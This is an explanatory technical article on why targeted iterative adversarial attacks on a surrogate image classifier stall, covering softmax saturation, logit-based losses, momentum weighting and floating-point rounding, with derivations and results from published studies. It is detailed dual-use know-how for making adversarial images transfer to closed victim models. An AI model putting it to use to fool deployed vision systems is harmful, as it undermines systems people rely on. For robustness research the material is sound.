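# Vanishing gradients in iterative adversarial attacks on a surrogate model, and how input transformations prevent them

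## What is an iterative attack on a surrogate model, and what does a stall look like?

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes a picture's pixel values and returns one label from a fixed list. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier returns a wrong label. The alteration can still work after the picture is printed and photographed. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) printed altered photographs on an office printer and viewed them through a phone's camera. An app on the phone recognised a clean print of a washing machine but mislabelled altered prints of the same photograph.

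An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a specific wrong label, the target class $t$, which the attacker chooses in advance. The two goals differ greatly on ImageNet, the collection of photographs in 1,000 classes used in most of this research. Kurakin and colleagues pointed out that an untargeted attack on ImageNet may only make the model mistake one breed of sled dog for another. A targeted attack can require the model to label a dog as an aeroplane.

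An attacker with full access to a network can calculate how each pixel value affects its output, but the operator of a closed system gives nobody that access. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes the usual workaround, in which the attacker trains a substitute network, builds adversarial examples on it with full access, and then uses them against the real target. The substitute is called the surrogate model, and the target is the victim model. An adversarial image transfers if it also fools the victim. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) explains that transfer is possible because networks trained for the same task learn similar boundaries between classes around a given image. The boundaries are unlikely to be identical, however, so an image can fall in a region that only the surrogate misclassifies.

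Targeted attacks that take many small steps tend to stall. After a time, further steps still change pixels but no longer make the image more likely to fool the victim model. A common explanation is that the gradient, which guides each step, shrinks towards zero once the surrogate gives the target class nearly all of its probability. Remedies include using a different loss function and randomly changing the image, such as by resizing it, before each step.

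### Logits, probabilities and the loss

A classifier reaches its label in two stages. For each class $i$ it first computes a raw score $z_i$, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

The probabilities add up to one, and the classifier returns the class with the highest probability. Suppose a network has only three classes and gives a picture the logits 8 for dog, 5 for cat and 4 for wolf. Softmax turns these into 93.6% for dog, 4.7% for cat and 1.7% for wolf. Researchers call the probability of a class the network's confidence in that class.

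The attacker also needs a single number that measures how far the output still is from the desired one. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the same loss that engineers minimise when they train a classifier. For a picture $x$ and a class $y$ it is the negative logarithm of that class's probability:

$$J(x, y) = -\log p_y$$

In the example, the cross-entropy loss for cat is about 3.07. It would fall to about 0.01 if the probability of cat rose to 99%, and to zero only if the probability reached 100%. A targeted attack alters the picture to lower the loss for the target class. An untargeted attack alters it to raise the loss for the correct class, without specifying which class the model should predict instead.

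### The iterative sign attack

The gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, $\nabla_x J$, is a list of derivatives, one for each pixel value. Each derivative gives the rate at which the loss would change if its pixel value alone rose slightly. A colour picture 299 pixels wide and high has 268,203 pixel values.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses this list once, in a single large step. Kurakin and colleagues repeated the step many times at a smaller size, which gives the iterative fast gradient sign method, or I-FGSM. In its targeted form the attack starts from the original picture, $x_0 = x$, and computes

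$$x_{k+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{\, x_k - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_k, t)) \,\}$$

One iteration runs as follows. The attacker feeds the current picture to the surrogate and computes the gradient. The sign function then reduces every derivative to $+1$ or $-1$ (or to 0, in the rare case of a derivative of exactly zero). Subtracting $\alpha$ times this sign moves each pixel value by the same amount $\alpha$, in whichever direction lowers the loss, however large or small its derivative was. Clipping comes last. It pulls back any value that has strayed more than $\epsilon$ from the original picture, and any value outside the valid range from 0 to 255. For a single pixel value with original $x$ and proposed new value $x'$, the rule is

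$$\min\{255,\; x+\epsilon,\; \max\{0,\; x-\epsilon,\; x'\}\}$$

The limit $\epsilon$ is the attack's budget. An untargeted attack is the same except that it uses the correct label instead of $t$ and a plus sign instead of the minus.

Iteration makes an attack far stronger on the surrogate but can weaken it on a victim. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compares untargeted single-step and ten-step attacks with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The single-step attack fooled ResNet-50 on 49.2% of the images and another network, VGG-16, on 54.6%. Taking ten smaller steps raised the rate on ResNet-50 to 99.6% but cut the rate on VGG-16 to 36.5%. Researchers call this overfitting, by analogy with a network that memorises its training data, because the image comes to exploit peculiarities of the surrogate.

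Three extensions of I-FGSM have become standard against overfitting, and attackers often run them together.

Momentum (MI), which Dong and colleagues introduced, replaces the current gradient with a running sum of past ones:

$$g_{k+1} = \mu\, g_k + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_k, t)}{\lVert \nabla_x J(x_k, t) \rVert_1}$$

The attack then steps along the sign of $g_{k+1}$. At the usual $\mu = 1$, all past gradients count equally. The update divides each gradient by the sum of its absolute values because the gradient's scale varied from one iteration to the next. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, momentum raised the error rate of VGG-16 from 36.5% to 57.9%.

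Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019) introduced kernel smoothing (TI, for "translation-invariant") in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* to find an alteration that would still work on slightly shifted copies of the picture. Averaging over every shift of up to ten pixels in each direction would take 441 gradients per step. They assumed that a small shift hardly changes the gradient, so they computed it once per step and blurred it. Each step follows the sign of $W * \nabla_x J(x_k, t)$, where $W$ is a small grid of weights and $*$ is convolution.

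Diverse inputs (DI) is an input transformation, a random change that the attack applies before it computes the gradient and does not keep in the final image. In *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), the attack 

resizes the picture with probability $p = 0.5$ to a random side length of 299 to 329 pixels, then pads it with zeros, at a random position, to 330 by 330. Otherwise it leaves the picture unchanged. The gradient becomes $\nabla_x J(T(x_k; p), t)$, with a new random $T$ at every iteration.

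In each iteration, an attack that uses all three transforms the image, computes the gradient, smooths it, and adds it to the running sum. It then takes the sign of each entry in that sum, steps in that direction, and clips the result.

### The common test

Researchers mostly compare targeted attacks on the same 1,000 pictures, which come from a contest at NIPS 2017, a machine-learning conference. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), the organisers collected pictures that no public dataset had used, labelled them with a pretrained ImageNet classifier and checked the labels by hand. Each picture also has an assigned target class, so different studies can use the same pairs of picture and target. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing adversarial images on human viewers, does not use the set, partly because some of the pictures have watermarks or look edited.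 These flaws matter in a study of what people notice, but much less when comparing two attacks on the same pictures.

The settings in *On Success and Simplicity* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020) recur in this literature. Zhao and colleagues allowed each pixel value to change by at most 16 of its 255 levels, usually written as 16/255. Kurakin and colleagues had already kept to that limit in most of their experiments, reasoning that viewers perceive such changes as slight noise, if at all. Zhao and colleagues ran the attack for 300 iterations with a step of 2/255, which took about three seconds per picture on a single GPU. They drew surrogates and victims from four families of network (ResNet, DenseNet, VGG and Inception) and used all three extensions in all their main comparisons.

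The score is the transfer success rate, the share of adversarial images that the victim model assigns to the target class. An image that the victim assigns to any other wrong class does not count.

### The curves of a stall

At a step of 2/255, a pixel value can move from its original level to the edge of the budget in eight iterations. The remaining 292 of 300 iterations can only rearrange values within the budget. Zhao and colleagues plotted success against the number of iterations, from 0 to 300, which shows whether the later iterations help. They compared two targeted attacks that differed only in the loss. One lowered the cross-entropy, and the other used what they call the logit loss, which drops the softmax and pushes up the target class's logit. In slides for a 2022 talk, they labelled the curves with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and DenseNet-121 as the victim.

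Zhao and colleagues called the performance of the cross-entropy and logit losses on the surrogate "equally perfect". On the victim, the two losses start with similar transfer. Transfer under cross-entropy rises at first and then nearly levels off, while transfer under the logit loss keeps rising well after that, so the gap grows with the number of iterations. A second pair of plots shows the probability that the victim gives the target class and that class's rank among all 1,000. The logit loss does better on both measures, so its advantage extends beyond a few images that happened to lie near the boundary.

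The stall is the flat stretch of the cross-entropy curve, where the attack has stopped improving against the victim. The picture may still be changing, since any pixel value with a nonzero derivative still receives a full step of 2/255, subject to clipping. A real attacker cannot see how the attack is doing against the victim. The attacker can measure success on the surrogate, but both attacks reach the ceiling there, and after that the success rate does not show which one is still making progress.

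The comparison also narrows down the cause. Both attacks used the same surrogate, budget, step size and transformations, so neither an exhausted budget nor the limits of ResNet-50 can explain the flattening under cross-entropy. Step size is also unlikely to be the cause, because Zhao and colleagues varied it and found that larger steps helped only slightly. This leaves the loss, and Zhao and colleagues blamed its shrinking gradient. Their explanation is plausible, but the curves alone do not prove it. The curves would look much the same if late cross-entropy steps stayed just as large but pointed in directions that work only on the surrogate.

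With cross-entropy as the loss, adding only momentum or smoothing (TI) to plain I-FGSM barely improved its poor targeted transfer. Adding only random resizing and padding (DI) improved it substantially, and combining all three worked best. Zhao and colleagues attribute DI's advantage over TI to its random transformation, which changes at every iteration, while TI's smoothing kernel stays fixed.

### Why untargeted attacks hid the problem

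In the same plot, the untargeted attacks climb steeply and are close to their final level after about ten iterations. Anyone who worked mainly on untargeted attacks therefore had little reason to run them for longer. They also had some reason not to, because Dong and colleagues had found in their momentum paper that the untargeted transfer of plain I-FGSM gradually fell as the number of iterations rose from one to ten. An untargeted attack also doesn't face the same obstacle as a targeted one, because it raises the loss for the correct class, which has no upper limit, while a targeted attack lowers a loss that cannot go below zero.

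The runs were short for practical reasons. Kurakin and colleagues set the number of iterations by a rule of thumb, the smaller of $\epsilon + 4$ and $1.25\epsilon$, which gives 20 for a budget of 16. With their step of one level per iteration, that was enough for the picture to reach the edge of the budget, and it kept the computation manageable. Xie and colleagues adopted the rule, and Dong and colleagues used ten iterations for most of their experiments. Targeted attacks also used short runs. Even the entry that won Dong and colleagues the targeted contest in 2017 ran for only 20 or 40 iterations, depending on the budget.

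Targeted attacks reach the edge of the budget long before they find the best image within it. Zhao and colleagues found that earlier studies of targeted transfer had typically stopped at 20 iterations or fewer, while the attacks were still improving. Stopping this early made targeted transfer look nearly hopeless for simple attacks, which encouraged researchers to train special networks for each target class instead. It also distorted comparisons between losses. In one test by Zhao and colleagues, an earlier replacement for cross-entropy performed better than cross-entropy on average after 20 iterations but worse after 100.

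They also objected to the short runs on security grounds, because a real attacker has no reason to stop after 20 steps when more computing time is readily available. Practice has since moved toward longer runs. The 2026 benchmark of Wang and colleagues runs untargeted attacks for 10 iterations and targeted attacks for 300, with the same budget of 16/255 and a slightly smaller step of 1.6/255.

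## Why does the gradient shrink once the surrogate is confident?

The gradient shrinks because the slope of the cross-entropy loss falls as the surrogate gives less probability to classes other than the target. *Towards Transferable Targeted Attack* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2020) gives the shrinking gradient as one of two reasons why targeted images transfer so poorly, the other being that the images stay too close to their original class. A short calculation shows which part of the gradient disappears and which part need not.

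### From the loss to the logits

Writing out the softmax inside $J(x,t) = -\log p_t$ gives

$$J(x,t) = -z_t + \log \sum_j \exp(z_j)$$

The first term has a derivative of $-1$ with respect to the target's logit and 0 with respect to every other logit. The second term has the derivative $\exp(z_i)/\sum_j \exp(z_j)$ with respect to any logit $z_i$, which is simply the probability $p_i$. Adding the two gives

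$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i} = p_i - y_i$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for the target class and 0 for all others. The derivative is therefore $p_t - 1$ for the target, which is never positive, and $p_i$ for each rival. A step that lowers the loss raises the target's logit and lowers the rivals' logits, and it weights each rival by its current probability.

The picture in the earlier example has logits of 8 for dog, 5 for cat and 4 for wolf. If cat is the target, the derivatives are $-0.953$ for cat, $0.936$ for dog and $0.017$ for wolf. The wolf derivative is much smaller in magnitude than the other two because wolf already has little probability.

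The three derivatives add up to zero for any picture because the probabilities add up to one, so adding the same amount to every logit leaves the loss unchanged. The zero sum also means that the rivals' derivatives total $1 - p_t$, the same size as the target's. Each derivative is at most $1 - p_t$ in size, so all of them approach zero as $p_t$ approaches 1.

The loss shrinks at the same rate as its derivative with respect to the target's logit, because $-\log p_t$ is almost exactly $1 - p_t$ when $p_t$ is close to 1. Once an attack has brought the loss down to 0.001, that derivative is about $-0.001$, and no further change to the picture can lower the loss by more than 0.001.

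### From the logits to the pixels

An attacker can change only the pixels, so the calculation has to continue backwards through the network. In a typical classifier, all layers but the last turn the picture into a list of numbers, the features $\phi(x)$. The last layer then computes each logit as $z_i = w_i \cdot \phi(x) + b_i$, where $w_i$ is a list of weights for class $i$ and $b_i$ is a constant. A change in the features moves $z_i$ at the rate $w_i$, so the gradient of the loss with respect to the features is

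$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \phi} = \sum_i (p_i - y_i)\, w_i = \sum_{i \neq t} p_i\,(w_i - w_t)$$

The second form uses the fact that $1 - p_t$ is the sum of the rivals' probabilities. Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023) derived it in *Logit Margin Matters* to compare cross-entropy with raising the logit margin directly. This margin is the target's logit minus a rival's, by default the highest rival's. The gradient of the margin over rival $i$ is $w_t - w_i$, which contains no probability. A step down the cross-entropy gradient combines these directions for all rivals, but it multiplies each by $p_i$, which approaches zero as the attack succeeds.

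Taking $1 - p_t$ out of the sum separates the size of this gradient from most of what sets its direction. Let $q_i = p_i/(1-p_t)$ be rival $i$'s share of the probability that the target does not have. The chain rule then gives the gradient with respect to the pixels as

$$\nabla_x J = (1 - p_t)\; D^{\top} \Big( \sum_{i \neq t} q_i w_i - w_t \Big)$$

where $D = \partial\phi/\partial x$ is the Jacobian of the network up to its last layer, a table of the rates at which each feature changes with each pixel value. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *S4ST*, write the same chain with the softmax part and the Jacobian side by side, and trace the vanishing to the softmax part.

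The factor $1 - p_t$ makes the gradient vanish. The bracket compares the target's weights with an average of its rivals' weights. The shares $q_i$ in that average add up to one however little probability the rivals have in total, and they depend only on the differences between the rivals' logits. In the example, dog has 98% of the non-target probability and wolf has 2%, so the bracket is almost exactly the dog weights minus the cat weights.

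The Jacobian $D$ does not involve the softmax and need not shrink when the surrogate becomes confident. It can shrink for other reasons, such as multiplying small derivatives through many layers, which causes the better-known vanishing gradient problem in training deep networks. The problem here has the same name but arises in a different factor of the gradient.

Zhao and colleagues provide some evidence that the Jacobian does not vanish. They attacked ResNet-50 with 100 images and recorded the loss, gradient size and target logit at each iteration. The cross-entropy loss soon approached zero. Under the logit loss, $-z_t$, the loss kept falling, the gradients stayed relatively large and the target logit became very large. The gradient of the logit loss is $-D^{\top} w_t$, so it passes through the same layers as the cross-entropy gradient, and those layers evidently still transmitted a strong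 signal late in the attack. The test is indirect, because the two attacks produce different images and $D$ changes with the image.

### How large a margin saturates the softmax

Softmax probabilities depend only on differences between logits, so it is possible to calculate how fast $1 - p_t$ falls as the margin grows. With a single rival and a margin of $m$,

$$1 - p_t = \frac{1}{1 + e^{m}}$$

If $n$ rival classes all have the same logit, the numerator becomes $n$ and the denominator becomes $n + e^{m}$. A target class on ImageNet has 999 rivals.

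| Logit margin | $1 - p_t$ with one rival | $1 - p_t$ with 999 equal rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.993 |
| 6 | 0.0025 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.043 |
| 20 | 0.000000002 | 0.000002 |

With one rival, raising the margin from 2 to 10 divides the factor by a little over 2,600. After that, each extra unit of margin divides it by about 2.7. Raising the margin from 10 to 20 would lower the loss by less than 0.00005. This is called saturation, where $p_t$ is so close to 1 that large changes in the logits barely change the loss. Li and colleagues illustrated it by plotting the two-class softmax as a surface, which is steep in the middle and almost flat where the target's probability is high.

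With many classes, the surrogate saturates at a much larger margin because the rivals' small probabilities add up. A margin of 10 over 999 equal rivals leaves the same factor as a margin of about 3.1 over one rival. The difference between these margins is the natural logarithm of 999, or about 6.9. Weng and colleagues used the two-class formula to illustrate that $p_t$ gets close to 1 once the margin passes 6, but on ImageNet that margin could leave as much as 71% of the probability with other classes. An attack can therefore fool the surrogate well before saturating it. At a margin of 2, the target might have less than 1% of the probability, but the network would still return its label because each rival would have even less.

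For a real image and a network with 1,000 classes, the factor must lie between the two columns. Usually a few rival classes have logits near the top and most have much lower ones, so the effective number of rivals is much smaller than 999.

The scale of the logits also matters. Doubling every logit keeps the predicted label the same but raises a margin of 10 to 20. Croce and Hein (2020) note in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that multiplying the logits by a large enough constant gives a network that predicts the same labels with probabilities close to 1. Margins therefore aren't directly comparable across networks, and an attacker can delay saturation by dividing the logits by a constant greater than 1, called the temperature.

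### What the logits do during an attack

Weng and colleagues measured the process on ResNet-50 by making 50 adversarial images from randomly chosen pictures, running each attack for 300 iterations. At each iteration they recorded the three highest logits, which normally belong to the target class and the two highest-scoring other classes. They also recorded the target's average margin over the 20 highest-scoring other classes, and averaged all the results over the 50 images.

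Under cross-entropy, all three logits and the margin rose rapidly in the first few iterations. The margin then levelled off at about 10. After that, the logits began to fall together, so the margin stayed about the same.

The plateau occurs roughly where the formula predicts. If twenty rival classes each had a logit exactly 10 below the target's, they would together have about 0.09% of the probability. The actual value of $1 - p_t$ must have been somewhat larger, because the other 979 classes add to it and because unequal logit gaps give the rivals more total probability than equal gaps with the same average. Even so, $1 - p_t$ had probably shrunk to a small fraction of its starting value, which is close to 1 for a target unrelated to the picture.

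The logits can fall together even though the attack is meant to raise the target's logit, because cross-entropy does not change when all logits move by the same amount, as Croce and Hein also note. Once the margin is wide, the target's logit can drop by several points without raising the loss, provided that the other logits drop too. The formula does not explain why the logits drift down rather than up.

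The formula also doesn't fully explain the plateau. I-FGSM uses only the signs of the derivatives, and shrinking every pixel's derivative by the same factor doesn't change those signs. The calculation shows that the gradient must shrink, but this must harm a sign-based attack in some less direct way.

Under the logit loss, by contrast, the target's logit and its margin kept growing throughout the run. The highest logit climbed past 150, compared with a peak of around 30 under cross-entropy. The logits of competing classes also rose considerably, which is unsurprising because the loss has no term to limit them.

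### Saturation at the end and at the start

For an untargeted attack, the correct class $y$ replaces the target class in the formula, so the factor is $1 - p_y$. On an image that the surrogate classifies correctly and confidently, this factor is small even before the attack takes its first step.

For the dog picture, the starting factor depends strongly on whether the attack is targeted. An untargeted attack starts with a factor of $1 - 0.936 = 0.064$, while a targeted attack towards cat starts with 0.953, about fifteen times as much. If the attack then swaps the two logits, so that cat has 8 and dog has 5, the factor falls to 0.064 for the targeted attack and rises to 0.953 for the untargeted one.

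Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) derived the corresponding factor for untargeted and targeted attacks, before and after success, in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*. Let $p_{\text{top}}$ be the probability of the top-ranked class. The factor is $1 - p_{\text{top}}$ for an untargeted attack before it succeeds and for a targeted attack after it succeeds. For an untargeted attack that has succeeded, the factor is $p_{\text{top}}$. After success, growing confidence in the wrong label therefore strengthens the gradient of an untargeted attack and weakens that of a targeted one.

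Each gain by an untargeted attack therefore enlarges the gradient, so once the attack starts making progress, it tends to escape saturation permanently. Once a targeted attack has fooled the surrogate, however, each further gain shrinks the gradient. Li and colleagues drew a related distinction between the two tasks. An untargeted attack only has to move away from the correct class, so continuing in a fixed direction works well, whereas a targeted attack has to find a minimum of the loss and may need to change direction as it approaches.

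An untargeted attack can stall at the start. Croce and Hein point out that when $p_y$ is close enough to 1, a computer's limited precision can round the gradient to exactly zero. A zero derivative has no sign to follow, so the pixel doesn't change, and a tester may mistake the failed attack for evidence that the network is robust. This seems to be a minor problem for transfer attacks on ordinary ImageNet classifiers, because untargeted attacks succeed quickly on the surrogate. In targeted attacks, saturation happens later, when the surrogate already predicts the target label and further steps serve only to fool the victim.

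### Why a larger margin might help transfer

The shrinking gradient matters to the attacker only if a margin of 10 on the surrogate is not enough for an image to transfer. It may not be, under the hypothesis that the victim's margin for an image equals the surrogate's margin $m$ plus a discrepancy $d$, which varies from image to image and is usually negative. The image transfers if $m + d$ is above zero. If $m$ stays at 10, every image with a discrepancy below $-10$ fails. Raising $m$ to 20 would let images with discrepancies between $-20$ and $-10$ transfer too.

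The argument holds only if $d$ stays roughly constant while $m$ grows. Overfitting to the surrogate would make $d$ fall about as fast as $m$ rose, so the extra margin would gain nothing.

Weng and colleagues' results fit the hypothesis. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and VGG-16 as the victim, the transfer success rate with cross-entropy rose from 17.4% after 20 iterations to 29.1% after 300. With the logit loss, under which the margin kept growing, it rose from 23.8% to 62.4%. A replacement loss that Li and colleagues designed to keep the gradient large saturated slightly later than cross-entropy and ended slightly higher, at 34.7%. However, this comparison covers only three losses, and they differ in the directions they move the image as well as in the margins they reach.

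Two other comparisons suggest that a wider margin doesn't always improve transfer. Zhao and colleagues tested the Carlini-Wagner loss, which widens the target's margin over the highest-scoring other class up to a chosen width. Increasing that width generally improved transfer up to a point and then made it worse. At every width they tried, the loss also did much worse than the logit loss, which ignores the other classes. They suggest that holding down other classes is unnecessary for transfer and interferes with raising the target's logit.

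The other comparison comes from Weng and colleagues' own experiments. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, cross-entropy with the logits divided by 5 raised the target logit less than the logit loss did, yet it transferred better to DenseNet-121 (77.8% against 71.8%). With VGG-16 as the surrogate, it transferred worse than the logit loss (7.8% against 13.9%). This comparison is weaker evidence than the Carlini and Wagner result, because the other classes' logits may rise along with the target logit and keep the margin from widening.

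A weaker form of the hypothesis is still plausible. An attack that stops widening the margin at saturation probably stops too early, but the benefit of a wider margin depends on how the attack obtains it.

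## If the attack uses only the gradient's sign, why does its size matter?

Plain I-FGSM moves a pixel value by the full step $\alpha$ whether its derivative is 0.5 or 0.0000005, so the shrinking factor $1-p_t$ cannot stall the attack by itself. Three other things could explain the stall. The direction that remains after the sign function removes the factor may be poor. Momentum adds gradients together before the attack takes the sign, so their relative sizes can matter. Limited numerical precision can also round parts of a very small gradient to zero.

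### What the sign leaves behind

Let $q$ be the list of the rivals' shares $q_i$ of the non-target probability, with 0 for the target. Let $e_t$ be the one-hot vector for the target, a list with 1 for the target class and 0 for every other class. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the logits is then

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z} = p - e_t = (1-p_t)\,(q - e_t)$$

The factor $1-p_t$ is positive, so the sign function removes it:

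$$\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J) = \mathrm{sign}\!\left( \Big(\frac{\partial z}{\partial x}\Big)^{\!\top} (q - e_t) \right)$$

The target's entry in $q - e_t$ stays at $-1$ throughout the attack, however confident the surrogate becomes, and the other classes' entries add up to $+1$. In exact arithmetic, the attack therefore keeps giving full weight to raising the target's logit and the same total weight to lowering the other logits.

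A different measure of the margin makes this clearer. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, compare the target's logit with all its rivals at once:

$$m = z_t - \log \sum_{j \neq t} \exp(z_j)$$

The quantity $m$ equals the ordinary logit margin when there is one rival, and is smaller by $\log n$ when there are $n$ equal rivals. The cross-entropy is exactly $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, so it falls whenever $m$ rises. A sign step that lowers the cross-entropy is therefore identical to one that raises $m$, which has no upper limit. Without momentum or rounding, attacks on the saturating cross-entropy and on $m$ would produce the same image at every iteration.

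Suppose an attack targeting the class cat has brought the logits to 8 for cat, 5 for dog and 4 for wolf. The derivatives of the loss with respect to these logits are $-0.064$, $0.047$ and $0.017$. Dividing them by the factor, 0.064, gives $-1$, $0.73$ and $0.27$. If cat's logit rises to 15, the derivatives become about a thousand times smaller, but dividing them by the new factor gives the same values.

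Suppose increasing a pixel value raises cat's logit at a rate of 2 and dog's at a rate of 3, and does not affect wolf's. The loss's derivative with respect to that pixel value has the same sign as $-2 + 0.73 \times 3$, which is about $+0.19$. The attack therefore lowers the pixel value, which reduces the target's logit but reduces dog's more. An attack that only raised the target's logit would raise the pixel value instead. If dog's logit then fell to 4, equal to wolf's, each rival would have a weight of 0.5. The sum would become $-2 + 1.5 = -0.5$, and the cross-entropy attack would now raise the pixel value.

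The direction thus depends on which rivals have the highest logits. A rival's weight falls exponentially as its logit decreases, so a rival 5 below the top one gets less than 1% of the top one's weight. Even with 999 rivals on ImageNet, a few classes can largely determine the gradient's direction, which shifts as other classes replace them. Some late steps may undo earlier ones. Others may exploit the surrogate's ranking of the rivals, which a victim model need not share. In either case, the attack could stop making progress while still taking full-sized steps.

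### How momentum brings the size back

With momentum, the attack takes the sign of a running sum of gradients. Let $v_s$ be the gradient at iteration $s$ without its factor, and let $p_t^{(s)}$ be the target's probability at that iteration. If the attack adds up raw gradients with $\mu = 1$, the sum is

$$g_{k+1} = \sum_{s=0}^{k} \big(1 - p_t^{(s)}\big)\, v_s$$

The sign function can remove a weight shared by the whole sum, but here each gradient in the sum has its own weight. Gradients from the start of the attack, when the surrogate gave the target almost no probability, have a weight near 1. Later gradients may have a weight of a thousandth or less.

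For example, suppose one pixel's derivative is $+1$ for ten iterations and then changes to $-0.001$. The sum would take 10,000 more iterations to return to zero, far more than the usual 300. If the later derivatives counted as $-1$ instead, the sum would return to zero after ten iterations, and the pixel's direction would reverse on the eleventh.

Li and colleagues call this problem "noise curing". They argue that as gradients shrink, older gradients dominate the accumulated sum and successive steps become nearly identical, so a targeted attack cannot change direction when it needs to.

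As evidence, they measured the cosine similarity between successive perturbations over 20 iterations, averaged over the first 10 of the 1,000 standard pictures. Cosine similarity is 1 for two perturbations in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. Under cross-entropy, it was very high in the last few iterations. It was lower under their replacement loss, which is based on Poincaré distance and has a gradient that grows as the image approaches the target.

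However, the cross-entropy attack in this measurement was the standard momentum attack, which divides each gradient by its L1 norm, the sum of its absolute values. This division removes the factor completely:

$$\frac{(1-p_t)\,v}{\lVert (1-p_t)\,v \rVert_1} = \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert_1}$$

Because the attack uses only the gradient's sign, a weak late gradient counts as much as a strong early one. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, but object that equal weighting ignores each gradient's strength. They report that the similarity stays high "even rescaled". If so, shrinking gradients cannot be the direct cause of that similarity, because rescaling cancels the shrinkage.

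Equal weighting is enough to make successive steps similar. At iteration 20, the newest gradient is one of 20 in the sum. Even if the gradients were at right angles to one another and equally long, the sums after 19 and 20 iterations would have a cosine similarity of $\sqrt{19/20}$, or about 0.97. The signs of those sums, which determine the actual steps, would have a similarity of about 0.86 if the entries behaved like normally distributed random numbers. Momentum with $\mu = 1$ therefore produces high similarity in any long run, whether or not the gradient vanishes.

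The runs also stopped too early to show much about saturation. Li and colleagues plotted the target's average probability on an axis that ends at 0.70, so the surrogate was not close to certain on average, although it may have been for some of the ten pictures. They also plotted the L1 norm of the gradient relative to its starting value, on an axis from one-eighth to four. The cross-entropy gradient shrank by at most a factor of eight on that axis, which still supports their basic premise. By comparison, the gradient shrinks about a thousandfold when the surrogate gives the target 99.9% of the probability.

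Li and colleagues' algorithm leaves out the division and adds each raw gradient to the sum. With cross-entropy, this version would be the most prone to noise curing. With the Poincaré loss, the effect reverses because later gradients are larger and so count for more. If gradients grew by 5% per iteration, the relative weights would be the same as in normalised momentum with $\mu$ at about 0.95. The lower similarity under the Poincaré loss could therefore come partly from giving old gradients less weight rather than from better directions.

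The argument about noise curing holds for an attack that adds up raw gradients, but not for one that first divides each gradient by its norm. Kernel smoothing (TI) does not change this, since a gradient that is a thousand times smaller is still a thousand times smaller after blurring. Two attacks that are both called momentum can therefore respond very differently to saturation, and a comparison of loss functions depends on which version the researchers ran.

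### When rounding removes the pull towards the target

A computer stores a number as a fixed number of significant binary digits, scaled by a power of two. This format can represent very small numbers, but adding a small number to a much larger one can leave the larger number unchanged. In 32-bit arithmetic, for example, adding 0.00000001 to 1 gives exactly 1.

The softmax contains such an addition. Standard software first subtracts the highest logit from every logit, so that no exponential is too large to store. Once the target has the highest logit, its exponential is 1 and the denominator is $1 + e^{-m}$. Barron and colleagues show that the second term is lost to rounding when $m$ passes a threshold. For a format with $b$ significant binary digits, the threshold is about $b \log 2$, which gives $24 \times 0.693 = 16.6$ for 32-bit numbers.

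Past this threshold, the computed $p_t$ is exactly 1, so the target's entry in the gradient, $p_t - 1$, is exactly 0. The rivals' entries stay nonzero because the software computes them directly as small numbers, without adding them to 1. They become 0 only when they are smaller than the smallest positive number in the format. *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors* (Yu and Xu, 2023) gives this second threshold as 16.64, 103.28 and 744.44 for 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit numbers.

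The table shows both thresholds for a target with a single rival. It includes bfloat16, a 16-bit format that covers a wide range of sizes but has fewer significant digits than ordinary half precision.

| Number format | Margin at which the target's entry becomes 0 | Margin at which the rival's entry becomes 0 |
|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 (16-bit) | 5.5 | about 92 |
| Half precision (16-bit) | 7.6 | 16.6 |
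| Single precision (32-bit) | 16.6 | 103.3 |
| Double precision (64-bit) | 36.7 | 744.4 |

The figure 16.6 appears twice because $2^{-24}$ is both the smallest positive number in half precision and the size below which single precision loses a number added to 1.

In practice, the rival's entry in single precision can become zero at a smaller margin than the table shows. Barron and colleagues put the limit near 88, where numbers become too small to store with full accuracy and some systems round them to zero. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (Mahmood, Verma and colleagues, 2025) gives an example consistent with this lower limit. A network that classified ballot bubbles as marked or unmarked had a zero gradient on an image with logits of 49.2 and $-48.6$, a margin of 97.8, but a nonzero gradient on a similar image with a margin of 36.6.

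Between the two thresholds, the attack keeps changing the input, but its gradient no longer includes the term that raises the target's logit. Barron and colleagues give the example of logits 9, $-9$ and $-9$, where the first class is the target and $m$ is 17.3. The correct derivatives are about $-3.0 \times 10^{-8}$ for the target and $1.5 \times 10^{-8}$ for each rival. Standard 32-bit software returns 0 for the target and the correct values for the rivals.

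The sign function can turn an error of $3 \times 10^{-8}$ into a full-sized step in the wrong direction. The error would be harmless if the attack moved each pixel in proportion to its derivative. Suppose increasing a pixel's value raises the target's logit at a rate of 4 and each rival's at a rate of 2. The correct sum is proportional to $-4 + 2 = -2$, so the attack should raise the pixel value. Without the target's entry, the sum is proportional to $+2$, so the attack lowers the pixel value and the target's logit falls.

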